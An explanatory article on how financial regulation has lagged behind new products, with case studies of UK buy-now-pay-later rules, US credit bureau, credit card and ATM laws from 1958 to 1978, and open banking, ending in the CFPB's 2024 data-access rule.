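# How financial regulation has followed new technology, and what this implies for AI systems that use personal data

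## What it means for regulation to lag behind a product

Financial regulation is the law governing who may lend, take deposits, move money or sell investments, and how they must treat their customers. Lawmakers wrote much of it, including rules for credit reports, payment cards and online loans, after large numbers of people already depended on these products, and sometimes after many had lost money. Regulatory lag is the time between when a product comes into wide use and when binding rules written for it take effect.

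Artificial intelligence has made this subject more important. Lenders use machine learning to judge applicants, and in 2026 general-purpose AI assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude that are not built for one sector) began reading people's bank account data. Finance has more than 50 years of experience with companies that collected personal data at scale before anyone had written rules for them. How long those rules took and what delayed them are useful evidence of what to expect for AI.

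### How a financial rule comes about

A rule usually begins when a legislature passes a statute giving an agency power over some activity. In the United States, the agency then publishes a proposed rule, collects public comments, answers them in a final rule and sets a date by which firms must comply. Firms that object can ask a court to strike the rule down, which may add years. In Britain, Parliament passes the act, the Treasury decides by order which activities fall under it, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees consumer lending and investment, writes the detailed rules after its own consultation.

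In a 2009 report on federal rulemaking, the US Government Accountability Office examined sixteen rules and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen. These figures count from when the agency began work, so they exclude the time the legislature took to grant it the power to make the rule.

Regulators also have faster tools, and during the lag these are mostly what customers get. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

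| Tool | What it is | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | An act of a legislature, which can create new duties and new powers | A year to many years |
| Agency rule | Binding requirements that a regulator writes under a statute | One to four years, sometimes far more |
| Guidance | A regulator's published reading of existing law | Weeks to months |
| No-action letter | A regulator's written statement that it does not intend to act against a named firm for a described practice | Months from the firm's request |
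| Supervision | Regular examination of firms that the regulator already oversees | Continuous |
| Enforcement action | A regulator's order, fine or lawsuit against a particular firm under existing law | Months, or years if the firm fights it |
| Regulatory sandbox | A scheme in which firms test a product on real customers for a limited time under a regulator's supervision | Months for each test |

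Guidance, no-action letters and enforcement actions are quicker than rules largely because they create no new duties. Guidance only interprets existing law, and the next head of the agency can withdraw it. A no-action letter protects one firm, and its competitors learn little from it. An enforcement action deals with past conduct, and other firms have to guess from the outcome how the regulator would judge theirs.

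Supervision depends on the regulatory perimeter, the legal line between activities that need a regulator's permission and those that do not. Firms inside the perimeter must hold a licence, let examiners inspect their records and follow conduct rules. A firm just outside it may sell something very similar without these obligations, and its customers often cannot tell the difference.

Lawmakers can apply rules to types of firm, such as banks, or to activities, such as lending. Activity-based regulation covers any firm that carries out the activity, whatever technology it uses. The main argument for this approach is that it is harder to escape. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business to escape rules that bind competitors doing much the same thing. A law that covers only banks encourages this among firms that can lend without being banks. But activity-based laws have exemptions too, and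 a business can grow just as well within an exemption.

### Why the rules come late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known explanation of why regulation lags. When a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many other things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, can arise even with a technology that takes forty years to spread. Collingridge thought governments could still act, and he advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, so that early mistakes do less damage.

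Speed is central to what writers on law and technology call the pacing problem. Larry Downes, in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), described technology as changing exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Gary Marchant and colleagues used "the pacing problem" in the subtitle of a 2011 collection on emerging technologies. On this view, the procedures for making law are too slow. If a rule takes four years to make and the product changes every six months, the rule may describe something that nobody sells any more. The remedy also differs from Collingridge's. He advised regulators who lack knowledge to keep their options open, whereas a regulator with a pacing problem may already know what is wrong and need a faster way to act.

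Neither account does much to explain why a regulator with the knowledge and power to act might still hesitate. The American law professors Brummer and Yadav (2018), in *Fintech and the Innovation Trilemma*, argue that regulators want clear rules, market integrity and financial innovation, but can achieve at most two. Clear rules that protect market integrity tend to be broad prohibitions, which shut out useful products along with harmful ones. Clear rules that allow innovation tend to be simple and light, and leave some risks uncontrolled. A regulator that tries to protect both market integrity and innovation ends up with exemptions, conditions and case-by-case decisions, so firms cannot tell in advance what the law requires.

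Brummer and Yadav trace this pattern from the New Deal through the liberalisation of the 1980s to the aftermath of the 2008 crisis. They think financial technology has made it worse, because new firms split a service among different companies and use methods with no track record. The trilemma is more a way of sorting choices than a finding. It would be hard to refute, because clarity, integrity and innovation all come in degrees and nobody has measured whether all three can rise together. It is useful because it suggests that delay or vagueness may be deliberate. A regulator may leave the law unclear because every clear rule it can think of would ban too much or permit too much.

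All of these accounts treat the law as reacting to products that arise independently of it. In finance, the law also affects which firms offer a product, because rules that weigh on one set of firms move business to another. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much business moved this way in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*. They use "shadow banks" to mean lenders that take no deposits and so escape much of banking law. Shadow banks' share of new American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and lenders that worked almost wholly online grew especially fast.

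The researchers first tested whether regulation had any effect. They took four burdens that had grown heavier for banks: capital requirements, the treatment of the right to service mortgages, lawsuits over past mortgages, and the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal supervisor whose banks passed to another. Each burden hit banks harder in some places than in others, so the researchers could compare changes in lending between heavily and lightly exposed areas, a method called difference in differences. In all four comparisons, traditional banks pulled back more where the burden was heavier, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

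Buchak and colleagues then built a model of competition between banks, online lenders and other shadow banks. In the model, regulation accounted for roughly 60% of the growth of shadow banking and technology for roughly 30%. The figures were up to 55% and 35% in a May 2017 working paper, which Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* summarised. Borrowers paid online lenders 14 to 16 hundredths of a percentage point more in interest, apparently for convenience.

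The comparisons between places are good evidence that heavier rules on banks pushed loans elsewhere. The percentages are weaker evidence because they depend on the model's assumptions and come from an unusual market. As Chicago Booth noted, the online lenders relied almost entirely on support from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that back much of American mortgage lending. The 60% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for other products. But in other markets too, when a new kind of firm grows quickly beside a regulated one, some of the growth may come from the difference in rules rather than from innovation.

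### Whether "lag" is the right word

Some lawyers dislike the idea of law falling behind. Contract law, the law of fraud and the rules against misleading advertising apply to a new product from its first day, even if no rule was written specifically for it. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, argued in 2007 that talk of law's race to keep up lumps together several different problems. Sometimes a technology needs a new law. In other cases, people are unsure how an existing law applies, or that law covers too much or too little, or it no longer serves a purpose.

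One of the episodes in Brummer and Yadav supports the objection. The American firm Betterment was a "robo-adviser", which invested $4.8 billion of clients' money by algorithm. When markets fell in June 2016 after Britain voted to leave the European Union, Betterment temporarily stopped trading for its clients, and it was doubtful whether it had properly told them that it might do this. No rule existed specifically for robo-advisers, so officials first had to work out which existing rules applied. By mid-September a regulator had nonetheless told the firm to revise its policies.

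Waiting can also be sensible. A rule written in a product's first year rests on guesses about how people will use the product, and a bad rule is hard to remove once firms have paid to comply with it. A regulator that waits can see which harms appear.

There are two good replies. First, general law is mostly enforced after the damage is done, one dispute at a time, and it seldom requires firms to take precautions, such as checking that a borrower can afford a loan. Second, a regulator learns from waiting only if it can observe the market, and it often can't observe products outside its remit. The FCA's *Woolard Review* (2021), an inquiry into consumer credit, reported difficulty in estimating even the size of the "buy now, pay later" loan market, because those loans were outside the FCA's remit. It had to rely on figures that some lenders chose to share.

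The objection is right that laws still apply to an unregulated product, and a long lag does not by itself prove that anybody failed. The lag is still worth measuring because it shows how long customers went without protections that lawmakers eventually decided they should have.

### Four dates, and a British example

Four dates are enough to compare products: when each launched, when it reached mass use, when a regulator first took formal action aimed at it, and when binding rules came into force. Regulatory lag is the time between mass use and binding rules. The regulator's first action divides this lag into the time officials took to respond and the time the state then took to bring binding rules into force. The date of mass use is the least certain of the four because companies publish user numbers when it suits them. The best available estimate is usually the date of the earliest credible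 count in the millions.

Buy now, pay later credit in Britain shows how the measure works. At an online checkout, the shopper chooses to pay in a few interest-free instalments, the lender pays the shop, and the shop pays the lender a fee. Most lenders also earn late fees, which in early 2021 ranged from nothing at Klarna to as much as £36 on a single order at Clearpay.

Buy-now-pay-later grew under an old exemption in British law, which left certain short-term, interest-free credit unregulated so that a supplier who let a customer settle an invoice late did not need a lender's licence. In *Letter from Chris Woolard to Economic Secretary*, Woolard (2021) traced the exemption to the Consumer Credit Act 1974, while his Review dated it to 1989. It originally covered up to four payments within twelve months, and the limit rose to twelve payments when the FCA took over consumer credit regulation.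 The higher limit explains only part of the market. Clearpay's four fortnightly instalments and Klarna's three monthly ones would have qualified under the old limit, but Laybuy's six weekly payments would not.

| Date | Buy now, pay later in Britain |
|---|---|
| Launch | By 2017, when lending came to £0.06 billion |
| Mass use | December 2020, when an FCA survey found 5 million users since the start of the pandemic |
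| First formal act by a regulator | 2 February 2021, the Woolard Review |
| Binding rules in force | 15 July 2026 |

The launch date is approximate. Vidal (2026), in *BNPL regulation is proof that industry and regulators can work together successfully*, an opinion piece from Clearpay's side, gives 2019 for that company, but the FCA's statement of the final rules, *PS26/1* (2026), includes a lending figure for 2017, so other firms were lending earlier. The law firm Wiggin, in *Buy Now Pay Later* (2026), and the trade publication Payment Expert, in *UK BNPL regulation* (2026), both confirm that the regime started on 15 July 2026 as planned. The lag was therefore about five and a half years, and the whole period from launch to rules was at least eight and a half.

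Officials noticed quickly. The FCA's board had commissioned the inquiry in September 2020 from Christopher Woolard, then the regulator's interim chief executive, and he reported within weeks of the survey. Because a financial services bill was before Parliament, he wrote to the Treasury before finishing the report and asked for action "with real urgency". He had found that shoppers often did not think of the product as credit, yet assumed they could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A person could run up around £1,000 of debt across several lenders without it showing on a credit file. At one major bank, more than one in ten of the customers who used these loans in November 2020 were already in arrears with mainstream lenders. The FCA's board agreed that the case for regulation was "strong and pressing".

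Nearly all the delay came afterwards. The Treasury opened its first consultation, *Regulation of Buy Now Pay Later consultation* (2021), in October of that year and responded the following June. It consulted again in 2023 on draft legislation, and a new Labour government began a third consultation in 2024 (Simpson and Hadrill, *Government consults on regulation of Buy-Now Pay-Later products*, 2024). The order that brought these products into regulation came on 14 July 2025, almost four and a half years after Woolard's report. The FCA then published its proposals within days and its final rules within seven months, and gave lenders five more months to prepare.

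The pacing problem therefore describes this case only in part. The regulatory process was slow, but paying in a few interest-free instalments works much the same way in 2026 as it did in 2020. Deciding what the rules should cover was difficult, because dentists use the same exemption for payment plans and sports clubs use it for membership fees, and Woolard had warned against regulating them by accident. That risk justifies some care over the drafting, but it is harder to see why it required three consultations.

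Collingridge's dilemma is more accurate here about regulators' knowledge than about their power to act. In 2017 the market was tiny and there was little evidence of harm. By 2021 there was evidence, but the industry was not firmly resisting regulation, and several lenders had told Woolard that they would welcome it. The trilemma describes the starting position well. The exemption for interest-free credit repaid in no more than twelve payments over no more than twelve months was very clear and left plenty of room for new products, but it weakened the protection of borrowers.

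Meanwhile, lending grew from £2.7 billion in 2020, counting only the lenders that had given the Review their figures, to more than £13 billion in 2024. According to FStech's *Buy Now, Pay Later lenders face FCA oversight from July 2026*, an FCA survey found that 10.9 million people, a fifth of British adults, used the product in the year to May 2024. The counts do not cover exactly the same things, but about twice as many people were borrowing without affordability rules as when Woolard called the matter urgent. Many of them probably came to no harm, since the credit is free for anyone who pays on time, and the Review described it as a useful alternative to expensive loans.

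Since July 2026, buy now, pay later lenders have had to check that borrowers can afford the credit, and dissatisfied customers can go to the ombudsman. Lending without the FCA's permission is now a criminal offence (Reed Smith, *FCA confirms final rules for regulation of buy now pay later sector*, 2026). Lenders without the right permission could register for a temporary one and then had six months to apply for full authorisation, so some may still be waiting for a decision in December 2026. The new rules cover lenders that finance purchases from another company's shop, but exempt merchants that offer the same interest-free instalments directly to their own customers.

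## Credit bureaus, credit cards and cash machines in the United States, 1958 to 1978

British officials saw the problem with buy now, pay later early but took years to write the rules. Congress, by contrast, paid little attention to American credit bureaus for decades, then had a law in force about three years after its first hearings on them. It passed that law in 1970 along with new rules for credit cards, and added statutes on discrimination in lending in 1974 and electronic payments in 1978. American regulators still apply all of them, including to products that nobody sold in the 1970s.

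### Cards in the post

On 18 September 1958, Bank of America mailed plastic credit cards, each with a $500 line of credit, to 60,000 residents of Fresno, California. The residents had not asked for the cards and had no warning, but more than 300 merchants had already agreed to accept them, according to Banker & Tradesman's *This Month in History*. Berg writes in *The Fresno Drop* that the bank chose Fresno because a failure there would attract little press.

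Mailing unsolicited cards solved a practical problem. Shoppers had no use for a card that shops refused, and shops had little reason to pay a fee of about 6% on each sale until many shoppers carried the card. The bank went on to send more than 2 million cards across California in the first few years, according to Bunk's *How Did America Become the Nation of Credit Cards*, and lost heavily to fraud and unpaid debts. a16z's *History of the Credit Card* (2019) puts delinquencies at over 20%.

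Chicago's banks fared worse when they mailed out their own cards in 1966. Most of the cards needed only a signature, so thieves who stole them from the mail could use them immediately for Christmas shopping. Some merchants billed the banks for goods on stolen cards and split the money with the thieves. The National's *At least the criminal credit card fiasco of 1966 had an upside* gives loss estimates of $6 million to $12 million and traces Congress's first substantial attempt to regulate bank cards, which took four years, to this episode.

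The resulting statute, enacted on 26 October 1970 (U.S. Congress, 1970), immediately banned companies from issuing credit cards except on request or to renew or replace a card the holder had already accepted. A second rule, which took effect ninety days later, limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The issuer could collect this only for use before the holder reported the loss, and only if it had warned the holder of the liability and supplied a stamped form for reporting a loss. In a dispute, the issuer bore the burden of proof.

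### Files that people could not see

A credit bureau collects records of how people pay their debts and sells reports on them to lenders. American merchants set up the first bureaus in the late nineteenth century to pool what they knew about their customers. From 1906, a national association let bureaus in different cities exchange files. The association reported that by 1960 its members covered every consumer who borrowed. The bureaus issued 60 million reports that year using filing cabinets, telephones and the post, according to Hunt's *A Century of Consumer Credit Reporting in America* (2005).

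The bureaus' customers were the lenders, insurers and employers who paid for reports, not the people the reports described. Some bureaus discouraged lenders from telling applicants which bureau had supplied a report, or even that one existed. Hunt argues that this arrangement produces too many falsely bad reports. A lender that trusts a falsely good report may lose the whole loan, whereas one that trusts a falsely bad report loses only the profit it would have made. Lenders therefore care more about defaults left out of a report than about defaults wrongly included. The rejected applicant may lose far more than that profit, but the loss does not appear in anyone's accounts.

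In 1966 a congressional committee was investigating a plan for a federal database that several agencies would share. The plan failed, but the hearings revealed that private credit bureaus already kept large parts of the population under surveillance, according to the historian Lauer's *Database Panic*. Credit Data Corporation had opened the first automated bureau in Los Angeles in 1965, and its rivals were hurrying to computerise too. Alan Westin, a privacy advocate, warned in 1968 that computers threatened civil liberties because they made files so easy to access.

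Hearings on the bureaus themselves began in 1968. One, on 16 May, dealt only with Retail Credit (House Committee on Government Operations, *Retail Credit Co. of Atlanta, Ga*, 1968). The company, which renamed itself Equifax in 1975, had built up files on millions of Americans since 1899. The files covered people's social, political and sexual lives as well as their debts (Trainor, *The Long, Twisted History of Your Credit Score*, 2015). Investigators gathered much of the personal detail by interviewing neighbours and co-workers, mainly for insurance reports. People found it hard to get investigators' mistakes corrected, according to *U.S. moves to curb prying*, a 1971 newspaper report (Papers Past).

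*The Fair Credit Reporting Act* (1971), a note in the *Duke Law Journal*, summarises what the Senate's banking committee concluded. Bureaus held files on more than 110 million people and issued over 97 million reports in 1967. People often could not find out that a report had harmed them or see what was in their file, and those who did see it had trouble getting mistakes corrected. The committee also objected to outdated court records, to subjective material with little bearing on credit, and to old failures being kept on record indefinitely.

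Bureaus also failed to keep the files confidential. In a broadcast on 17 March 1969, CBS News described how it had invented a company, rented a mailbox and written to twenty bureaus for reports on people whose names it had picked from telephone books. Ten bureaus sent the reports without asking questions. CBS intercut this account with an interview in which the head of the bureaus' trade association insisted that only legitimate lenders could obtain a report. Twenty requests are too few to estimate how often bureaus were careless, but the ten replies showed that this assurance was false.

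### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

Shortly before Congress adjourned in 1970, the Senate added the credit reporting and credit card rules to a bill about secret foreign bank accounts, a tactic that some members of the House resented. Senator William Proxmire did much to get the rules passed. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) took effect on 25 April 1971.

The Act first limited who could obtain a report. A bureau could supply one for decisions about credit, insurance, employment and certain government licences or benefits, under a court order, or on the person's written instructions. It could also supply one to a business with some other "legitimate business need", a loosely worded category, in a transaction with that person. New customers had to identify themselves and certify their purpose, and the bureau had to make a reasonable effort to verify both. These checks would probably have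 made it harder for CBS's invented company to obtain reports.

People who asked and proved their identity also gained the right to learn the "nature and substance" of everything in their files except medical information. They could also learn who had received a report in the previous six months, or the previous two years if the recipient was an employer. But a bureau only had to explain the file in person or by telephone, and did not have to provide a copy. It could also withhold the names of neighbours and acquaintances who had talked to its investigators, so a man described as a heavy drinker might not learn who had said so.

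If he disputed the remark, the bureau had to reinvestigate within a reasonable time, unless it had good grounds to think the complaint frivolous. It had to delete anything that proved false or that it could no longer verify. If the disagreement continued, he could add a short statement to the file. The bureau could limit the statement to a hundred words if it helped him write it. If he asked, the bureau also had to tell recent recipients of his report about a deletion.

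Bureaus had to leave bankruptcies out of reports after fourteen years, and most other adverse items after seven. These limits did not apply to reports for loans or life insurance of $50,000 or more, or for jobs paying at least $20,000, so bureaus had a reason to keep the old items on file. The Act did not ban sensitive subjects. The 1970 text does not require bureaus to expunge data on race, sexuality or disability, although Trainor writes that it did. Bureaus could still report on a person's "mode of living" if the person was notified when someone ordered such an investigation.

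The last of the main rights was the right to a notice. If a report contributed to a company's decision to refuse someone credit, insurance or a job, or to charge them more for credit or insurance, the company had to tell them so and name the bureau. Proxmire told the Senate that people would learn the reasons for a refusal, but the text did not require companies to give reasons. Even so, the notice made the other rights usable, since few people will ask to see a file they don't know about. Hunt cites an analysis of disputes at the three national bureaus in 2002, in which the vast majority came from people who had just received such a notice.

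In return, the Act protected the bureaus from some lawsuits. A person who learned of false information through these procedures could not sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence outside the Act, unless the bureau or its source had acted with malice or intent to injure. The person could still sue under the Act for negligent or wilful breaches of it. A bureau that followed reasonable procedures but still made a damaging mistake might therefore owe nothing.

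Accurate reports could also lead to unfair decisions, because the FCRA did not stop a lender from refusing a woman credit for being divorced. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which became law on 28 October 1974 as an addition to the *Consumer Credit Protection Act* (1968), banned lending discrimination based on sex or marital status. Credit bureaus had made the problem worse by often merging a wife's record with her husband's. *What Credit Reports Used to Look Like*, an article on Credit.com, describes a woman's report from the late 1970s on which somebody had crossed out her husband's name and written hers above it.

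In 1976 Congress extended the ban on discrimination in lending to race, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds. It also required lenders to give reasons when they refused credit, in what is now called an adverse action notice. This became harder when lenders began using machine-learning models to make the decision.

### Cash machines and the cost of a theft

Chemical Bank opened what is usually counted as the first American cash machine in 1969, on Long Island. The cards for these machines took money directly from a bank account, so a victim of fraud had to recover money that was already gone, whereas a victim of credit card fraud could refuse to pay the bill. The $50 limit on cardholders' liability, set in 1970, did not clearly apply to cash machines because it covered credit. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act became law on 10 November 1978. In its opening findings, Congress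 said that how existing law applied was "unclear" and that the parties' rights and liabilities were "undefined" (reprinted in U.S. Code, *Electronic Fund Transfers*, 2015).

The Act limits what customers can lose, and the limit rises if they are slow to report. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card is missing loses at most $50. One who takes longer can lose up to $500. If a bank statement shows an unauthorised transfer and the customer does not report it within 60 days, there is no limit on losses from later transfers that a report would have prevented.

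Suppose a thief steals a debit card, the owner notices the same day, and the thief takes $2,000. The worked examples in the CFPB's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* show that the owner's liability depends on both when the thief takes the money and when the owner reports the theft.

| Owner reports | Thief takes the $2,000 | Most the owner can lose | Least the bank can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
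| After one day | Before the report | $50 | $1,950 |
| After ten days | In the first two business days | $50 | $1,950 |
| After ten days | Later, but before the report | $500 | $1,500 |
| More than 60 days after the statement | Before the 60 days run out | $500 | $1,500 |
| More than 60 days after the statement | After the 60 days run out | $2,000 | Nothing |

The last row applies when the statement showed an earlier theft that the owner overlooked. In the second row, the ten-day delay costs the owner nothing extra, because the money was taken before the deadline and a prompt report would not have saved it. The bank has to prove that earlier notice would have prevented the loss. If a thief takes money without using a card or code, the owner owes nothing as long as they report it within 60 days of the statement.

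These limits give the bank a reason to prevent fraud. In the first row, the bank saves $1,950 for each theft of this size it prevents, so it gains from any precaution that costs less than that per theft prevented. Only the bank can set withdrawal limits, block missing cards and redesign its machines. Customers can notice a missing card before anyone else does, and the rising limits give them a reason to report it. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, does not reduce a customer's protection.

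We cannot tell from the rules alone how much fraud the limits prevented, because banks had other motives for making the machines secure, such as keeping customers' trust. But a bank that could make its customer bear the whole $2,000 loss would clearly have had less reason to spend money on security.

The $50 and $500 amounts were unchanged in June 2026, when eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* was last updated. Inflation has reduced them to about a fifth of their 1978 value, so the protection has become more generous without any vote in Congress. Its main weakness is that a transfer counts as unauthorised only if somebody other than the customer made it. The protection usually doesn't cover a customer whom a fraudster persuades to send money. It also usually doesn't cover a customer who lends a card to a friend who then withdraws too much, at least until the customer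 tells the bank to stop accepting the friend's withdrawals. Payments by AI agents raise a similar question.

### How long each product waited

No agency had a specific mandate over these products at the start, so the third row below gives the first formal step in Congress.

| Date | Credit bureaus | Bank credit cards | Cash machines and debit transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Late nineteenth century | 18 September 1958 | 1969 |
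| Mass use | By 1960 | Late 1960s | Late 1970s, a rough estimate |
| First formal act | Hearings in 1968 | After the Chicago mailings of 1966 | October 1974, a national commission on electronic transfers |
| Binding rules in force | 25 April 1971 | 26 October 1970 for the ban, January 1971 for the $50 limit | February 1979 for the loss limits, May 1980 for the rest |

The lag between mass use and regulation was at least eleven years for credit bureaus, and longer if mass use came before the industry claimed full coverage. For bank cards, the lag was a few years if counted from the late 1960s, when Hunt says they became widely adopted. It was closer to a decade if counted from the first 2 million cards in California, but many recipients may never have used those cards. Cash machines had loss limits at about the time they became common.

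The harm from credit cards was easy to see, because banks lost millions and prosecutors indicted shopkeepers. Credit files probably took longer to regulate largely because the people they harmed often didn't know the files existed. Cash machines came last, when Congress already had the credit card rules to copy. The 1978 Act reused the $50 figure, the issuer's duty to prove its case and the idea of an "accepted" card. It also repeated the ban on unrequested cards, but let banks mail a debit card that would not work until the customer asked to activate it.

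### Data brokers

Congress wrote the FCRA as the bureaus were moving from paper to computers, and did not need to rewrite it afterward. The act defines a file as all the information a bureau keeps on a person, "regardless of how the information is stored". The rights it gives people depend on how companies use the data. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act similarly covers payment orders given through a terminal, a telephone or a computer, so it applies to banking apps.

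People used these rights, though not in large numbers. In 1989, consumers asked for about 9 million reports, roughly 2% of those the bureaus produced that year. They disputed about 3 million, and bureaus changed about 2 million, according to industry figures in Hunt. Some of the changes were routine updates, so the figures do not give an error rate.

But a definition based on use leaves out companies that sell the same information for other uses. Under the FCRA, a "consumer report" is information from a bureau that someone uses, expects to use or collects to decide whether a person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose on the statute's list. A company that compiles profiles of people and sells them to advertisers can argue that it does not produce consumer reports and is not a bureau. If that is correct, those people have no right under the FCRA to see or correct their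 profiles.

Data brokers, companies that buy, package and resell personal data, were a recognised problem by 1989. That year, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Industry Does a Poor Job of Protecting Privacy, Study Says* reported on research by David Linowes, who had chaired a presidential commission on privacy. He found that the number of these firms was growing and that there were few controls on the use or accuracy of the data.

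The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, has acted against some of these companies. The FTC reports that Spokeo, which sold profiles to recruiters and background checkers, paid a penalty of $800,000. The case was comparatively easy because those customers were using the profiles to judge job applicants. The FTC also ordered TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, to stop selling marketing lists based on its credit files, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 2001. A broker that assembled a similar list from other sources could argue that the ruling did not apply to it.

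On 13 December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010 to oversee consumer finance, proposed to treat many data brokers as credit bureaus. The rule would have limited sales of consumer data for purposes outside the Fair Credit Reporting Act, such as marketing (Orrick's *CFPB withdraws its proposed rule on data brokers*, 2025). Brokers objected that the Act did not cover them. Many companies also worried about "credit header" data, the name, address and Social Security number at the top of a credit report, which they use to verify identities and detect fraud (American Banker's *CFPB kills proposal to rein in data brokers*).

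The CFPB withdrew the proposal on 15 May 2025, under new leadership. Its notice, *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), said that the proposal did not match the agency's changed policy objectives or its current interpretation of the FCRA, which it was revising. The notice also mentioned doubts about the agency's authority to issue such a rule. On the same day, the CFPB dropped a plan to extend the rules on electronic transfers to newer payment systems, such as those in video games (National Law Review's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance and Proposed Rules on Data Broker, Video Game Payments* (2025)).

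The credit bureaus' trade association, CDIA (2025), welcomed the decision and said the proposal had conflicted with the Act's plain text. The privacy group EPIC (2025) condemned it, arguing that many brokers already meet the Act's definition and that their sales help scammers and endanger survivors of domestic violence. The Act ties the definition to particular decisions about a person, which favours the brokers. But it covers information that a company collects only "in part" for those decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that selling the data to a different buyer always puts it outside the law.

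Congress could settle the argument by amending the definition. In its notice, the CFPB promised only to propose a new rule if it later decided one was necessary.

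## Apps that read customers' bank accounts, 1999 to 2026

Unlike data brokers, which usually collect information without asking the people it describes, budgeting and payment apps get the customer's permission to read a bank account. For years, customers had to give the app their bank password. American companies began offering such services in 1999, when VerticalOne and Yodlee gathered a person's balances from several banks onto one web page. By 2024, at least 100 million Americans had authorised some company to read their financial data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025).

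Most apps pay a data aggregator, a company such as Plaid or Yodlee, to collect customers' account data from banks and pass it on. Many customers have never heard of the aggregator that holds their data.

### Logging in as the customer

Aggregators at first relied on screen scraping, which means logging in with the customer's password and collecting account data from the bank's web pages. Suppose a woman installs a budgeting app. She picks her bank in the app and types in her bank username and password. The aggregator's software enters them on the bank's website. If the bank texts her a security code, the app asks her for that too. The software then copies the balances and transactions from each account's page and sends them to the app in a standard format. The aggregator keeps the password so that it can log in again, often several times a day.

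Software that logs in as a customer can see whatever she can see, including her address, her loans and every payment on her statements. An app that only needs to confirm an account number gives the aggregator the same access as one that plans her budget. A few years of payments can reveal her salary, illnesses and religion. The aggregator can also keep a copy of the data. In 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that Yodlee was selling transaction data, with the names removed, to investment firms, which could use it to estimate how well companies were doing.

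A customer who has given an app her bank password cannot easily withdraw permission. The aggregator may still have the password after she deletes the app, and changing it cuts off every other app that uses it. At many banks, anyone with the password can make payments as well as see the balance.

Banks complained that the constant logins burdened their servers and were hard to distinguish from a thief's attempts to use stolen passwords. An aggregator with millions of passwords was also an obvious target for thieves. If a thief used a stolen password to empty an account, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally required the bank to refund the customer, even if the bank had no contract with the aggregator. Banks also had a commercial motive to restrict access, because the apps used the data to compete with them. First Union, an American bank, sued an aggregator in 1999, and in 2015 several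 of the largest banks temporarily restricted aggregators' access. Outsiders could not easily tell how far security concerns motivated these actions, because blocking an aggregator also blocks the competitors that depend on it.

### Access through an API

The alternative is an API (application programming interface), a controlled connection through which one company's software can get particular data from another's. The app sends the customer to her bank's website, where she logs in and chooses which accounts to share. The bank then issues a token, a string of characters that replaces the password but works only for that app and the data she chose. The token can expire, and she can cancel it without affecting her other apps.

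An API does not control what the app or the aggregator does with the data after receiving it. If the API is the only way to reach the data, the bank can also refuse requests, send less data than its website displays or charge for access. With scraping, an app could reach any account whose owner agreed, even if the bank objected. Rules for APIs therefore have to restrain the banks as well as the companies that receive the data.

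### Europe and Britain

In continental Europe the argument was mostly about payments. Sofort, a German company founded in 2005, let online shoppers pay by entering their bank login on Sofort's page. German banks' terms barred customers from sharing their logins, until Germany's competition authority found in 2016 that these terms unlawfully restricted competition. The European Central Bank had published draft security recommendations for such services in January 2013, and the European Commission proposed a law covering them that July.

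The result was the second Payment Services Directive, which the EU adopted in 2015 and began applying on 13 January 2018. It required companies that read accounts or start payments to have a licence or registration. Banks had to give these companies access if the customer consented. Banks could not demand a contract first, so they had little opportunity to charge for access. A company that read accounts could use the data only for the service the customer had explicitly requested.

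From 14 September 2019, technical standards required a company to identify itself to the bank instead of posing as the customer. Banks could build an API or adapt their customer website for this access. A bank with an API had to keep the website available as a backup unless its regulator granted an exemption. The standards made scraping in disguise unlawful for payment accounts, but the directive did not cover savings products, pensions or mortgages.

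The EU did not require a single design for the APIs. Banks built them to several standards and with uneven quality, so small apps still needed aggregators to handle the differences. Customers also had to prove their identity to the bank again every 90 days or lose the connection, and many did not. The EU lengthened the period to 180 days in 2023.

Britain applied the same directive but added a stronger measure. The Competition and Markets Authority had investigated retail banking and found that only about 3% of personal customers changed banks in a year. Its order of February 2017 required the nine largest banks to pay for a new body to write a common API standard, and to adopt that standard. The authority wanted to make banks compete, but the order also improved security.

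British open banking, which requires banks to share account data with third parties the customer has authorised, began in January 2018. It took two years to reach a million users and had about 15 million by July 2025, though some people may be counted more than once. A common standard and a legal right of access did not create immediate demand, but they gave companies a dependable basis for developing services.

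The EU is now replacing its directive. The Commission proposed new payment rules in June 2023, and the Parliament and member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. Banks will have to give customers a dashboard where they can see every company with access to their account data and withdraw permission. A separate proposal on financial data access would extend sharing to savings, investments and loans, and let institutions charge a reasonable fee for supplying the data.

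### Fourteen years to a rule in the United States

Congress gave Americans a right to their financial data in 2010. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the 2008 crisis, requires financial companies to provide this data electronically when a customer asks, subject to rules from the CFPB. The CFPB began work on those rules in 2016, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026). The bureau issued an advance notice in 2020 (USLAW, *CFPB's 1033 Open Banking Rule*), a full proposal in 2023 and a final rule in October 2024.

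More than fourteen years had passed since the statute, and about eight since the agency started work. Those eight years were roughly twice the average time that the Government Accountability Office found in 2009.

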